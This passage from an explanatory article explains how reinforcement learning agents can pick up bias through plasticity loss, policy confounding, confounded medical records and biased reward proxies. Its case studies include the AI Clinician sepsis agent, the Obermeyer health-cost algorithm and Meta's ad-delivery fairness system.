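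In the failing networks, most units had gone dormant, meaning they almost never became active, and the weights had grown steadily. These are symptoms, though, and *AltNet* (2025) notes that the precise cause remains unknown. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, *continual backpropagation*, resets the network a little at a time throughout training. It scores each unit by how much it contributes to the next layer and occasionally replaces the incoming weights of the least useful unit with new random ones. In one experiment, this happened about once every 200 updates per layer. The reset unit's outgoing weights start at zero so that it doesn't disturb what the network already does. With this method and a mild penalty on large weights, the ant kept improving for the whole experiment.

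One of their results is evidence against the idea that networks simply favour what they learn first. In another picture task, the network received five new classes at a time until it had 100, and kept training on the old ones throughout. Loss of plasticity left it 5 percent less accurate than a network trained from scratch, but gave the earliest classes no advantage over the latest. To produce a disparity between groups, loss of plasticity would have to combine with some other difference between them, such as one group's circumstances changing while another's stay the same.

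### Policy confounding

A network that learns well can also fail when conditions change, if its own policy has narrowed what it sees. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call this *policy confounding* and illustrate it with a small maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal only at the start, but can remember it. It then walks to the far end, where it earns 1 point for entering the goal of the same colour and loses 1 for entering the other. It also loses 0.1 for each step.

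The agent learns to take the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one. Once it always does so, it no longer needs to remember the signal, because its location gives the answer. If the two signals are equally common,

Pr(green | agent chose the upper path) = 1  
Pr(green | something else put it there) = ½

The agent's training data contain only cases of the first type, so it has no reason to distinguish between the types. The researchers then put ice in the middle of the maze, which makes the agent slip from the upper path to the lower one or vice versa. An agent that received a green signal now ends up on the lower path and heads for the purple goal.

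Suau and colleagues measured how much an agent's choices changed when they swapped the signal in its memory. After 10,000 training steps, the signal strongly affected the agent's decision near the end of the upper path. By 100,000 steps, it had no effect there. The agent had learned the correct rule while it was still exploring, then lost it after settling on a routine.

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations an agent was trained on and those it meets in use. The agent's own policy contributed to the shift here, although people usually attribute distribution shift to changes in the world, such as the ice. The agent could have walked the same unusual routes in the original maze, but its policy had stopped it from taking them, so it was unprepared for them.

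Old experience in the replay buffer is harmful when the network overfits it, as in the primacy bias, but it helps when it contains situations that the agent no longer visits. DQN, an algorithm that learns from old records, coped with the ice when its buffer held 100,000 records, but did worse when it held only the latest 10,000, nearly all of them from the settled routine. Continued exploration also helped. DQN coped even with the small buffer if it kept choosing 10 percent of its actions at random. PPO coped when 20 percent of its actions were replaced with random ones, although the same noise was not enough in a second maze.

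A change to the learning rule may help too. In *Breaking Habits*, Suau (2025) studied the *advantage*, which is the value of an action minus the average value in situations that the agent treats as the same. Suppose an agent on the upper path always heads for the green goal, and the signal was green in 95 percent of these cases and purple in 5 percent. If we ignore step penalties, its average score is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. A success then has an advantage of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 and a failure has an advantage of −1 − 0.9 = −1.9, so each failure influences the update 19 times as much as each success. In three simple environments, agents trained on advantages coped with unfamiliar routes, while agents trained on plain values did not. Using advantages can't be a complete solution, because PPO normally uses them and still failed on the ice. Suau also found that details such as the number of examples per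 update matter.

### Language models

Developers usually train a language model on example answers (*supervised fine-tuning*) before reinforcement learning begins. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether too much fine-tuning makes the model harder to improve. They fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights on mathematics examples, going through them either 2 or 32 times, then applied the same reinforcement learning and averaged the scores over eight tests.

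| Preparation | Before reinforcement learning | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 passes | 9.1 | 17.0 | 7.9 |
| 32 passes | 10.0 | 14.9 | 4.9 |
| 32 passes, then repair | 5.4 | 17.5 | 12.1 |

The model with 32 passes looked slightly better beforehand but ended up worse, because it had become so overconfident that it rarely produced alternative answers to learn from. The repair moves every weight halfway back to its value before fine-tuning, then restores the original values of the few units most responsible for the overconfidence. The 12.1-point gain overstates the benefit of the repair, since part of it only recovers performance that the repair destroyed, but the final score is still 2.6 points higher than without the repair. With a larger model and customer-service tasks, the difference shrank to 1.4 points.

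Making a model larger seems to delay the loss of its ability to learn, but not prevent it. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models on eight languages in rotation and regularly tested how efficiently a copy of each could learn Vietnamese (*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*). A model with 5 million weights began to learn Vietnamese less efficiently after the first rotation, and one with 83 million only after the seventh. Their largest model had 314 million weights, far fewer than a commercial chatbot, and the experiment involved no reinforcement learning.

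Early success during reinforcement learning can have much the same effect as early luck. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) found that training disproportionately reinforces the problems a model could already solve at the start, and that the model can lose the ability to solve others. Developers have also used a kind of reset, as in NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025), where a penalty kept the model close to a reference copy of itself. When progress stalled or scores fell, the researchers replaced the reference with a recent version of the model and cleared the optimiser's running averages, which often allowed further improvement. The reset let the model move further from its old policy, but it didn't change the model's weights, so it erased nothing the model had learned.

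Ordinary tests may not reveal these effects. In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, Schulz (2026) trained pairs of identical small models on a simple game. Both models in a pair received the same rewards in the same order, but only one model's rewards depended on its answers. That model later learned a new task faster in all eight pairs. On two of the four versions of the new task, it started out performing worse than the other model, so a test of its answers at that point would have ranked it lower.

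### Would this happen with decisions about people?

None of these studies measured how an agent treats social groups. They used games, simulated robots, small mazes, pictures and language exercises. Applying their results to lending or hiring requires several assumptions.

For a fault in how the network learns to explain lasting bias, the agent would have to keep training the same network for a long time. Dohare and colleagues point out that developers commonly discard the old network and train a new one on old and new data together, which removes any effect of the old weights. The early data would also have to differ between groups. If a bank's first thousand customers included few members of a minority, and the network overfitted to those customers, its errors could fall mainly on that minority. Finally, later evidence would have to reach the agent. A simulated robot sees the result of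 everything it does. But a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so its network could stay wrong even if nothing is wrong with how it learns.

Policy confounding needs only a settled routine and a change that disrupts it. Suppose an agent sends applicants with steady incomes to an online form and everyone else to a branch, and later decides on their loans. After a while, it could ignore income when making that decision, because where someone applied already reveals it. If the online form then stops working in rural areas, people there with steady incomes will have to apply at a branch, and the agent will refuse them.

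A bank could check for the effects of training history by repeating the experiment that Nikishin and colleagues ran on the failed agent's data. It would train a new network on the existing records and compare its error rates for each group with the old network's. A disparity that disappears in the new network came from the way the old one was trained, while one that remains may come from the records, the reward or the system's design.

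## What does an agent learn from records of human decisions?

A hospital cannot let an untrained agent experiment on patients, but it has years of records of what its doctors did and how their patients fared. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from such records. Here the doctors are the *behaviour policy*, the people or system whose decisions produced the data. Most reinforcement learning in healthcare is offline, as Zhao notes in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026).

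An offline agent learns from the outcomes of the doctors' decisions as well as the decisions themselves, so it can favour those that turned out well and avoid copying a bad habit. Whether it succeeds depends on why the doctors chose as they did and how often they departed from the habit.

### How a helpful drug can look harmful

Suppose a hospital has records of 100 patients with severe illness and 100 with mild illness. A drug raises the recovery rate from 40 to 50 percent in severe cases and from 80 to 90 percent in mild ones. Doctors gave it to 80 of the severe patients and 20 of the mild ones.

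| Patients | Treated | Treated and recovered | Untreated | Untreated and recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 80 | 40 (50%) | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| Mild | 20 | 18 (90%) | 80 | 64 (80%) |
| All | 100 | 58 (58%) | 100 | 72 (72%) |

If the records leave out severity, the agent can learn only from the bottom row, and it estimates that the drug does harm. It therefore treats no one and predicts that 72 percent will recover. Only 60 percent do, compared with 65 percent under the doctors and 70 percent if everyone got the drug. Severity is a *confounder*, something that affects both the decision and the outcome. Ten times as many records in the same proportions would produce the same error with greater statistical confidence.

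Real intensive care data show the same pattern. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock*, used ordinary statistics, not reinforcement learning, to study 2,415 patients whose blood pressure had collapsed after an infection. All of them received the standard drug, norepinephrine. Of those who also got vasopressin, 53.8 percent died, compared with 38.1 percent of those on norepinephrine alone. But the vasopressin patients were sicker to begin with, and after adjustment for 24 recorded characteristics the gap shrank to 1.6 percentage points, well within the margin of error. For epinephrine, the difference went from 6.6 points more deaths before adjustment to 9.7 points fewer after it, but this apparent benefit did not reappear in a second, smaller database.

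### Reweighting the records

Before using a new policy, a hospital will want to estimate how well it would do. The usual tool is *importance weighting*, which counts some patients more than others so that the old records resemble what the new policy would have produced. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give the basic formula:

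estimated value = (1/N) Σ wₙ Rₙ  
wₙ = Πₜ π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ)

N is the number of patients, and Rₙ is the total reward for patient n. The weight wₙ is the product of one ratio for each decision in that patient's treatment. Each ratio is the probability that the new policy would take the recorded action aₜ in state sₜ, divided by the probability that the doctors would take it.

To evaluate "treat everyone" in the example, each treated severe patient gets a weight of 1 / 0.8 = 1.25, each treated mild patient gets 1 / 0.2 = 5, and untreated patients get 0. The estimate is (1.25 × 40 + 5 × 18) / 200 = 70 percent, which is correct. If the records omit severity, the doctors appear to have treated a random half of the patients, so every treated patient gets a weight of 2 and the estimate is 2 × 58 / 200 = 58 percent. Importance weighting can correct for the doctors' habits only if the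 records include what the doctors based their decisions on.

It also needs variety in the recorded decisions. If the doctors never gave the drug to some type of patient, the formula divides by zero, and the records don't show how those patients would have responded to the drug. Recommender systems have a similar problem with items they never showed, and lenders with applicants they refused.

### Actions that doctors rarely took

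A neural network will produce a value for such an action anyway, and its updates spread any error to other estimates. As in the overtraining test that Hussing and colleagues repeated, no new experience arrives to expose the mistake. Choosing the action with the highest estimate makes this worse, because that action is often the one the agent overrates most. Suppose ten treatments are each worth 50 points, and each estimate is off by a random amount of up to 20 points either way. The highest estimate will average about 66.

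Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, used a simulated hopping robot to show how much it matters whether an agent chooses the actions it learns from. In one test, two agents used the same algorithm and trained on the same data, but only one of them chose the actions that produced the data. The other did much worse in every trial. A third agent learned from a million steps by an expert and still failed. It drifted towards actions the expert had never taken, because nothing in the data showed that they were bad.

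Their solution was to restrict the agent to actions similar to those in the records. They proved that a simple version of this method does at least as well as the behaviour policy when starting from any recorded state in a *deterministic* environment, where the same action in the same state always has the same result. Patients don't respond to treatment deterministically, so the proof doesn't extend to medicine.

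*Conservative Q-learning* allows any action but marks down the ones that lack support. To the usual training error it adds a multiple of this penalty, averaged over the recorded states:

log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) over recorded actions

The first term is close to the highest value the agent assigns to any action. If it values an untried action at 10 and the recorded one at 5, the penalty is about 5. If it values the untried action at 0, the penalty is about 0.01. Training therefore lowers high values for untried actions. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that the agent then improves its policy using a lower bound on the policy's value, so it is more likely to underestimate a policy than to overestimate it.

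This pessimism protects patients from risky extrapolation, but it also keeps the agent close to past practice, including past discrimination. Suppose the drug helps severe patients equally in groups A and B, but doctors have seldom given it to group B. A simple pessimistic agent scores each option by its recovery rate minus 1/√n, where n is the number of patients who received it.

| Group | Treated | Recovery rate | Score | Untreated | Recovery rate | Score |
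|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 50% | 39 | 20 | 40% | 18 |
| B | 10 | 50% | 18 | 90 | 40% | 29 |

The agent treats group A but not group B, although its raw estimates are correct and identical for both groups. Without the penalty, it would have treated everyone and ended the disparity. In this case, ten times as many records in the same proportions would bring group B's scores to 40 with the drug and 37 without, and the agent would treat both groups.

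Newer methods are designed to be less pessimistic. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use longer stretches of each record to update value estimates, which brings the estimates closer to the behaviour policy's true values. They report performance at least as good as the behaviour policy's. That guarantee is useful, but it covers only average reward, so an agent could meet it while treating one group as badly as the doctors did.

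Pessimism also doesn't correct for confounding. In the earlier example, the agent has data on 100 treated and 100 untreated patients, so the penalty is the same for both options and the agent still rejects the helpful drug. Zhao notes more generally that conservative methods limit extrapolation but cannot recover a causal effect that the data don't identify.

### The AI Clinician

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known attempt to learn treatment from records. Its agent recommended doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis, a severe infection that damages the organs. The researchers used records of 17,083 intensive care admissions, divided into four-hour steps. They sorted patients' conditions into 750 states and the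 possible dose combinations into 25 actions. The agent received 100 points if the patient was alive after 90 days and lost 100 if not.

The researchers estimated the value of the agent's policy at 84.5 points and the doctors' at 56.9, using 79,073 further admissions at other hospitals. Mortality was also lowest among patients whose doses happened to match the agent's advice. The agent recommended less fluid and more vasopressor, on average, than the doctors gave.

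Both kinds of evidence are weaker than they look. Gottesman and colleagues, who included three of the AI Clinician's creators, had examined them earlier that year with a similar agent. A single mismatch between the doctors' actions and the agent's reduces a patient's weight to zero, and if doctors choose the agent's preferred action 70 percent of the time, the chance that they do so 13 times in a row is only 1 percent. In their data, only 25 of 3,855 test patients counted on average. Those patients' stays lasted 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for patients in general. One estimator ranked a policy of never treating anyone highest, because the only patients it counted for that policy were those healthy enough for doctors to leave untreated.

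Comparing the doses patients received with the doses the agent recommended also failed as a test of the agent's advice. Mortality was lowest near the recommended dose even when Gottesman and colleagues replaced that advice with random doses or no drugs at all. Doctors give the largest doses to the sickest patients, so the patients whose doses were far from the recommendation were mostly those already likely to die.

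Some of the agents the researchers trained had an alarming tendency to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Most such patients in the records were treated aggressively and many died, while almost no records showed what happened to those left untreated. The recommendations also depended on chance. When the researchers re-sorted patients into 100 states from different random starting points, the new policies agreed with the original on only 26 percent of treatments.

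Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that in the AI Clinician's own results, a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors. They argued that importance weighting leaves out the hard cases, since an agent can keep a death from counting against its score by recommending something the doctors didn't do. They built a version of the system and showed that it recommended no treatment for a patient during hours of dangerously low blood pressure.

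Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that this was a single patient, treated by a different model trained on a different set of patients. They also noted that their agent recommends more vasopressor than doctors give, so it can't be benefiting from the healthy patients who make the no-drug policy look good. That answers one form of the objection but doesn't show that 84.5 is the right score.

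The reply also offered evidence that its simulation of intensive care was accurate. Under the doctors' policy, 22.47 percent of simulated patients died, compared with 22.5 percent of real patients. But a badly confounded model can pass this test, because the test checks only the policy that produced the data. In the drug example, a model that ignores severity correctly predicts 0.5 × 58 + 0.5 × 72 = 65 percent recovery under the doctors' policy, but it is still wrong about the drug.

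Komorowski and colleagues had limited the agent to actions that doctors took fairly often. In 513 of the 750 states, it recommended an action that more than 5 percent of doctors had taken, and in the other 237 it recommended a rarer one. The researchers described the system as "nowhere near ready as a medical device". The agent generally preferred vasopressors over fluid. Clinicians commenting on the McMaster Optimal Aging Portal describe a large trial that compared the two approaches in early septic shock and found no difference in deaths after 90 days. However, the trial applied each strategy uniformly, while the AI Clinician adjusted its doses to the patient.

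### Clinical systems in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies often address a narrower question. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, trained an agent to decide when patients already on norepinephrine should start vasopressin. Their study, known as OVISS, covered 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals. According to Lesnick's summary for clinicians, the agent recommended vasopressin for 87 percent of patients, while doctors gave it to 31 percent. The odds of death were 19 percent lower when care matched the agent's advice, after adjustment for other differences.

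*ABC'S of AI*, a guide to reading such studies, advises caution because the benefit in OVISS is larger than randomised trials would suggest. The trials' pooled relative risk of death is 0.95, with a range from 0.87 to 1.04. Part of the gap arises because OVISS reports an odds ratio. If 40 percent of patients would otherwise die, its result equals a relative risk of about 0.88, just inside the trials' range. The trials also didn't test the agent's choice of patients and timing. But Zhang and colleagues found that confounding was the greatest concern for vasopressin, and the agent's policy, which nearly triples its use, is far from the doctors' practice. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical care doctor Natalie Achamallah warns that OVISS does not show that reinforcement learning is better than clinicians at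 these decisions.

Whether a learned policy scores better than the doctors can also depend on the algorithm. On one set of sepsis records, *Reinforcement Learning for Individual Optimal Policy from Heterogeneous Data* (2025) scored the doctors at −6.13, where higher is better. Two standard offline methods scored −7.32 and −7.09, while a new method that accounts for differences in how patients respond to treatment scored −5.40. With standard errors of around 2, the data can't establish which policy is best.

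A system can perform well on average and still give poor advice for particular patients. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested a system that recommends whatever worked best for similar patients in the past. It isn't a reinforcement learning agent, but it learns from the same kind of records, and the researchers evaluated it with importance weighting. Across 6,928 patients, it scored better than the doctors. By two of four measures of complexity, its advantage was significantly smaller for complex cases. Its estimated score for those cases was lower than the doctors', but the difference was not statistically significant.

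The researchers then gave six complex cases to 228 critical care physicians. Without help, the physicians chose one of the best treatments 47 percent of the time. Always following the system's top recommendation would have meant choosing one 32 percent of the time, but physicians who saw that recommendation did so 56 percent of the time, partly because they adjusted bad recommendations to similar treatments. The improvement from 47 to 56 percent was not statistically significant. Still, the result suggests that a policy's score on old records may not reliably predict its effect in a hospital where doctors can overrule it.

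Evidence about social groups comes from a much smaller study. *Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing* (2025) trained policies on 12 weeks of records from 207 people in a programme to reduce opioid misuse. A policy that used all the available information gave more treatment to patients who were younger, more educated, non-Hispanic or male. It also had the highest estimated value in most comparisons. It is hard to tell from the records whether those patients really benefited more or the agent had learned a distortion in the data. Removing personal characteristics has a drawback too, because a policy that ignored patients' information and chose at random was perfectly fair by the study's measure but less effective.

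### Can an agent surpass the people it learned from?

An offline agent can outperform everyone in its records by combining their best decisions. Suppose one doctor stabilises 80 percent of patients and cures half of those, while another stabilises 40 percent and cures 90 percent of those. If patients who aren't stabilised don't recover, the doctors' overall recovery rates are 40 and 36 percent. An agent that learns to stabilise patients like the first doctor and cure them like the second would achieve a recovery rate of 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 percent, although neither doctor combines the two. *A Conservative Approach for Few-Shot Transfer in Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that offline agents often outperform the behaviour policy, which is the policy that generated their data, if it is reasonably good and they have enough data from it.

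The same ability could remove discrimination. If some doctors treated a group well and others did not, an agent that maximises recovery has a reason to follow those who did. But the calculation assumes that "stable" means the same thing for both doctors' patients. If the second doctor stabilises only the healthiest 40 percent, the 90 percent cure rate will not apply to the first doctor's patients, and the agent's combined estimate will be wrong.

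A more radical answer is to discard human decisions altogether. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without any human games. It then beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. That earlier version had started by learning from human games, and may have picked up human players' habits from them.

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, want agents to learn mainly from their own experience. They write that an agent trained on human reasoning from 1,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in theistic terms, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by testing it against the world, which an agent that only imitates people cannot do. Silver has since founded Ineffable Intelligence,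 a company that trains agents without any human data, according to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*.

Go is an unusually favourable case for this argument. A computer can simulate the game perfectly, so an agent can try terrible moves millions of times without hurting anyone, and the rules determine who won. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier agents of this kind did not progress from simulations with a precisely defined reward to open-ended problems in the real world. They expect agents that act in the world over long periods to do so.

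Medicine has no perfect simulator, and one built from patient records still reflects the doctors' decisions. After a million practice rounds in a simulator based on the 200 patients above, with severity left out, an agent would rate the drug as harmful with high confidence. *Medical world models* (2026), a review of such simulators, warns that they can amplify bias when they are wrong.

Real experience solves the confounding problem if chance decides who gets the treatment. If the hospital had given the drug to a random half of its severe patients and a random half of its mild ones, 70 percent of treated patients and 60 percent of untreated ones would have recovered, and even an agent with no data on severity would have learned that the drug works. A randomised trial is thus medicine's version of exploration, but it is slow compared with the training of AlphaGo Zero, which played millions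 of games in days. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* trial describes a trial comparing earlier and later use of vasopressin, the issue on which OVISS's agent disagreed with doctors. BiotechHunter's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* page gives an enrolment of 2,050 patients and two and a half years from the start date to the cut-off for the main results.

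Learning from direct experience also does not remove a disparity that comes from accurate knowledge of an unequal world. If patients from poor areas recover less often after an operation because they cannot afford follow-up care, an agent rewarded for each recovery would give scarce operating slots to wealthier patients, even if it had never seen a human decision.

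## How does the choice of reward bring bias in?

A reward for each recovery at least measures what the hospital cares about. But designers often can't record what matters, so they reward a *proxy*, something they can record instead. A health insurer might use spending as a proxy for illness, and recommender systems commonly use engagement, such as clicks, as a proxy for what people value. If the proxy undervalues one group, even an agent with perfect data and unlimited exploration will disadvantage that group.

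### A reward with a built-in error

Write the measured reward for choosing a person as

r = u + b

where u is the true value of choosing that person and b is the error in the measurement. An error that is the same for everyone doesn't change who ranks highest, but an error that differs by group does. An agent that maximises r will choose a person from group A over one from group B whenever

u_A − u_B > b_B − b_A

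Suppose a clinic has one place on a support programme. A patient from group A would gain 9 points of health from it and a patient from group B would gain 10, but the clinic's measure understates gains in group B by 3 points. The measured rewards are therefore 9 for the patient from group A and 7 for the patient from group B.

| Stage of training | Chance of choosing B | Average measured reward | Average true value |
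|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 50% | 8.0 | 9.5 |
| Partly trained | 25% | 8.5 | 9.25 |
| Fully trained | 0% | 9.0 | 9.0 |

As training continues, the score the engineers see rises, while the real benefit falls and the gap between the groups widens. More exploration would only confirm that the measured rewards are 9 and 7.

The same error does more damage when places are scarce. Imagine two equally ill groups, A and B, each with 100 patients whose true needs are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a measure that scores everyone in group B 20 points too low. If the agent fills 100 places by measured need, it gives 60 to A and 40 to B. With 60 places the split is 40 to 20, and with 20 places B gets none.

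### Health spending as a proxy for health need

The best-documented case of this error comes from American healthcare. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial program that picks out patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, health systems apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. The program predicted each patient's medical costs for the next year from the current year's insurance claims, without using race. Patients with scores in the top 3 percent qualified automatically, and doctors considered the rest of the top 45 percent.

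The researchers had the scores and health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large teaching hospital. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than White patients with the same scores.

Yet the program predicted costs about equally well for both groups. In the top 5 percent of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. The bias came from choosing cost as the target. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients. If spending on White patients is the baseline, this difference is b. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes for the difference, including practical barriers to getting care, low trust in the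 health system and discrimination by doctors.

To see how much the target mattered, the researchers trained three new predictors on the same kind of data and compared each one's top 3 percent.

| What the predictor estimates | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
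| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients. The study's most quoted figure is a larger increase, from 17.7 to 46.5 percent, in the Black share of patients who qualified automatically. It comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients with sicker Black ones until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. But the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which are not known in advance, so the retrained predictors are a better guide to what a new target can achieve.

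Human review did little to correct the scores. The patients who enrolled were 19.2 percent Black, compared with 18.3 percent if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients, where Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses in total than White patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health with cost cut this excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

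This program was a prediction system, not a reinforcement learning agent. The same lesson applies to agents because people choose an agent's reward, just as they choose a predictor's target, and training optimizes for that choice. If an agent enrolled patients and received their next year's spending as its reward, it would learn to rank them just as a perfect cost predictor does. An agent may even do more harm, because its actions can change spending, while a predictor only estimates it. For example, an agent rewarded for reducing spending could succeed by making appointments harder to get.

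### Who sees a job advert

Advertising platforms make a similar choice. Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) ran an advert for careers in science and technology and asked the platforms to show it to men and women alike, but fewer women saw it. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) lists this result among the early evidence of bias in recruitment. Lambrecht and Tucker attributed it to other advertisers competing harder for women's attention, which makes women more expensive to reach. An algorithm that maximises views on a fixed budget will therefore show the advert mostly to men, even if nobody thinks women are less suited to the job. The reward is views per dollar, and the price difference acts as b.

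Predicted clicks can have the same effect. On Meta's platforms, Facebook and Instagram, adverts compete in an automatic auction each time a user reaches a free slot. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The *estimated action rate* is the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the advert. Suppose an employer bids $10 a click, the quality score is zero, and the system predicts that 2 percent of men and 1.5 percent of women will click. The advert is then worth 20 cents when the user is a man and 15 cents when the user is a woman. If the best rival advert is always worth 17 cents, this difference of half a percentage point in predicted clicks means that every man sees the job advert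 and no woman does.

Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) developed a way to separate the platform's influence from the advertiser's by running pairs of adverts with neutral targeting, so that differences in who saw them came from the delivery algorithm. Imana and colleagues recount that the results were skewed by gender and race. In Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (October 2026), the lawyer Berty Bannor describes a ruling by the Dutch human rights institute that Meta discriminated by sex in showing job adverts. The evidence came from the campaign group Global Witness, which had paid to run adverts for real vacancies with gender-neutral words and pictures.

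### Meta's Variance Reduction System

In June 2022 the US government sued Meta over housing adverts and settled with the company at the same time. According to the Justice Department's summary of *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, then the legal maximum, and agreed to build a system to reduce disparities in who sees such adverts. This is the *Variance Reduction System* (VRS). Its name refers to the gap between the people who could have seen an advert and those who did:

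variance = ½ Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

The sum runs over the groups. A group's *eligible share* is its share of the target audience's views of all adverts in the past 30 days. Its *delivered share* is its share of the views of this advert. If men and women each have an eligible share of 50 percent but men account for 40 percent of this advert's views, the variance is ½ (0.1 + 0.1) = 10 percent.

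The VRS does use reinforcement learning. Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Meta's own account of the system, describe an agent that adjusts bids during the auction. Its state has two parts: a string of numbers that summarises the user's activity, and a record of which groups have so far seen too little of the advert. It can raise the advertiser's bid or leave it alone. Its reward arrives after a batch of views and equals

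views by under-served groups − views by over-served groups

If women are under-served and a batch of ten views goes to seven women and three men, the reward is 4. The agent isn't told which of the ten users were women. Its network gives each user a score, and training adjusts the scores until they add up to the reward for the batch. Over many batches, a high score comes to mean that the user probably belongs to an under-served group. So the network learns to infer gender or race from people's activity, although Meta gives it neither. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* makes the legal point that, if the system works, its effect is the same as if it had used those characteristics directly.

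Raising one bid doesn't affect which user comes next, so the agent only needs to maximise the immediate reward, as in a bandit problem. Timmaraju and colleagues trained it offline on simulated auctions in which it had acted at random, so the data did not reflect the habits of an earlier decision-maker. They fixed its policy before using it. One agent handles gender and another handles race, and the bid goes up only if both vote to raise it.

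A second version also lowers bids when the vote is against raising them. Meta measured how far each version reduced the proportion of housing adverts with a variance above 10 percent:

| Version | Gender, simulated | Race, simulated | Gender, live | Race, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises bids only | 84% | 51% | 54% | 30% |
| Raises and lowers bids | 92% | 68% | 76% | 54% |

The live test lasted two weeks. Timmaraju and colleagues attribute the weaker live results to the demands of running the system at scale and to differences between the simulator and real auctions.

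### What the correction cost

Imana and colleagues conducted the first independent test on real adverts. They ran the same adverts with and without the VRS, in 36 pairs with a budget of $20 each. In all 18 comparisons that measured race, the variance by race was above 10 percent without the VRS and below 10 percent with it. This result is less conclusive than it sounds because the researchers didn't have Meta's eligible shares. They estimated them by averaging the delivered shares of the adverts that had used the VRS, so those adverts were bound to look closer to the target than the others.

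The evidence on reach and price doesn't depend on that estimate. The VRS reduced the number of people an advert reached by 9.8 percent on average and raised the cost of reaching a thousand people by 12 percent. For a hair product advert that the ordinary algorithm showed mostly to Black women, four of six comparisons showed *levelling down*, in which both groups saw the advert less.

The settlement's measure of fairness is a proxy. It counts views rather than people, so an advert seen once by each of 100 men and 100 times by one woman would have no gender variance if men and women made up equal shares of the eligible audience. It also gives equal weight to every advert with enough views. Meta has to bring the variance by race below 10 percent for 81 percent of adverts with at least 1,000 views. Using data on political adverts, Imana and colleagues calculated that the largest 19 percent of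 adverts could account for 79 percent of all views. They don't show that Meta has exploited either gap, only that it could and still comply.

In their tests, the simpler method of splitting a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, for Black women, Black men, White women and White men, reached more people in every group than the VRS did for the same money. However, *Into the Unknown* (2026) explains that platforms do not let US advertisers target housing, credit or job adverts by demographic group. Meta would therefore probably have to split the budgets itself.

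Meta has voluntarily extended the VRS to job and credit adverts, but a small test in 2025 found that it had little effect on them. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair advert as housing, 43 to 44 percent of its views went to Black users. When they labelled it as a job or credit advert, the share was 55 to 60 percent, close to the 60 to 65 percent without the VRS. In May 2026, *Into the Unknown* described the system as still operating for all three categories. The Justice Department had announced that court oversight would last until June 27, 2026.

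### Is the reward the easiest part to fix?

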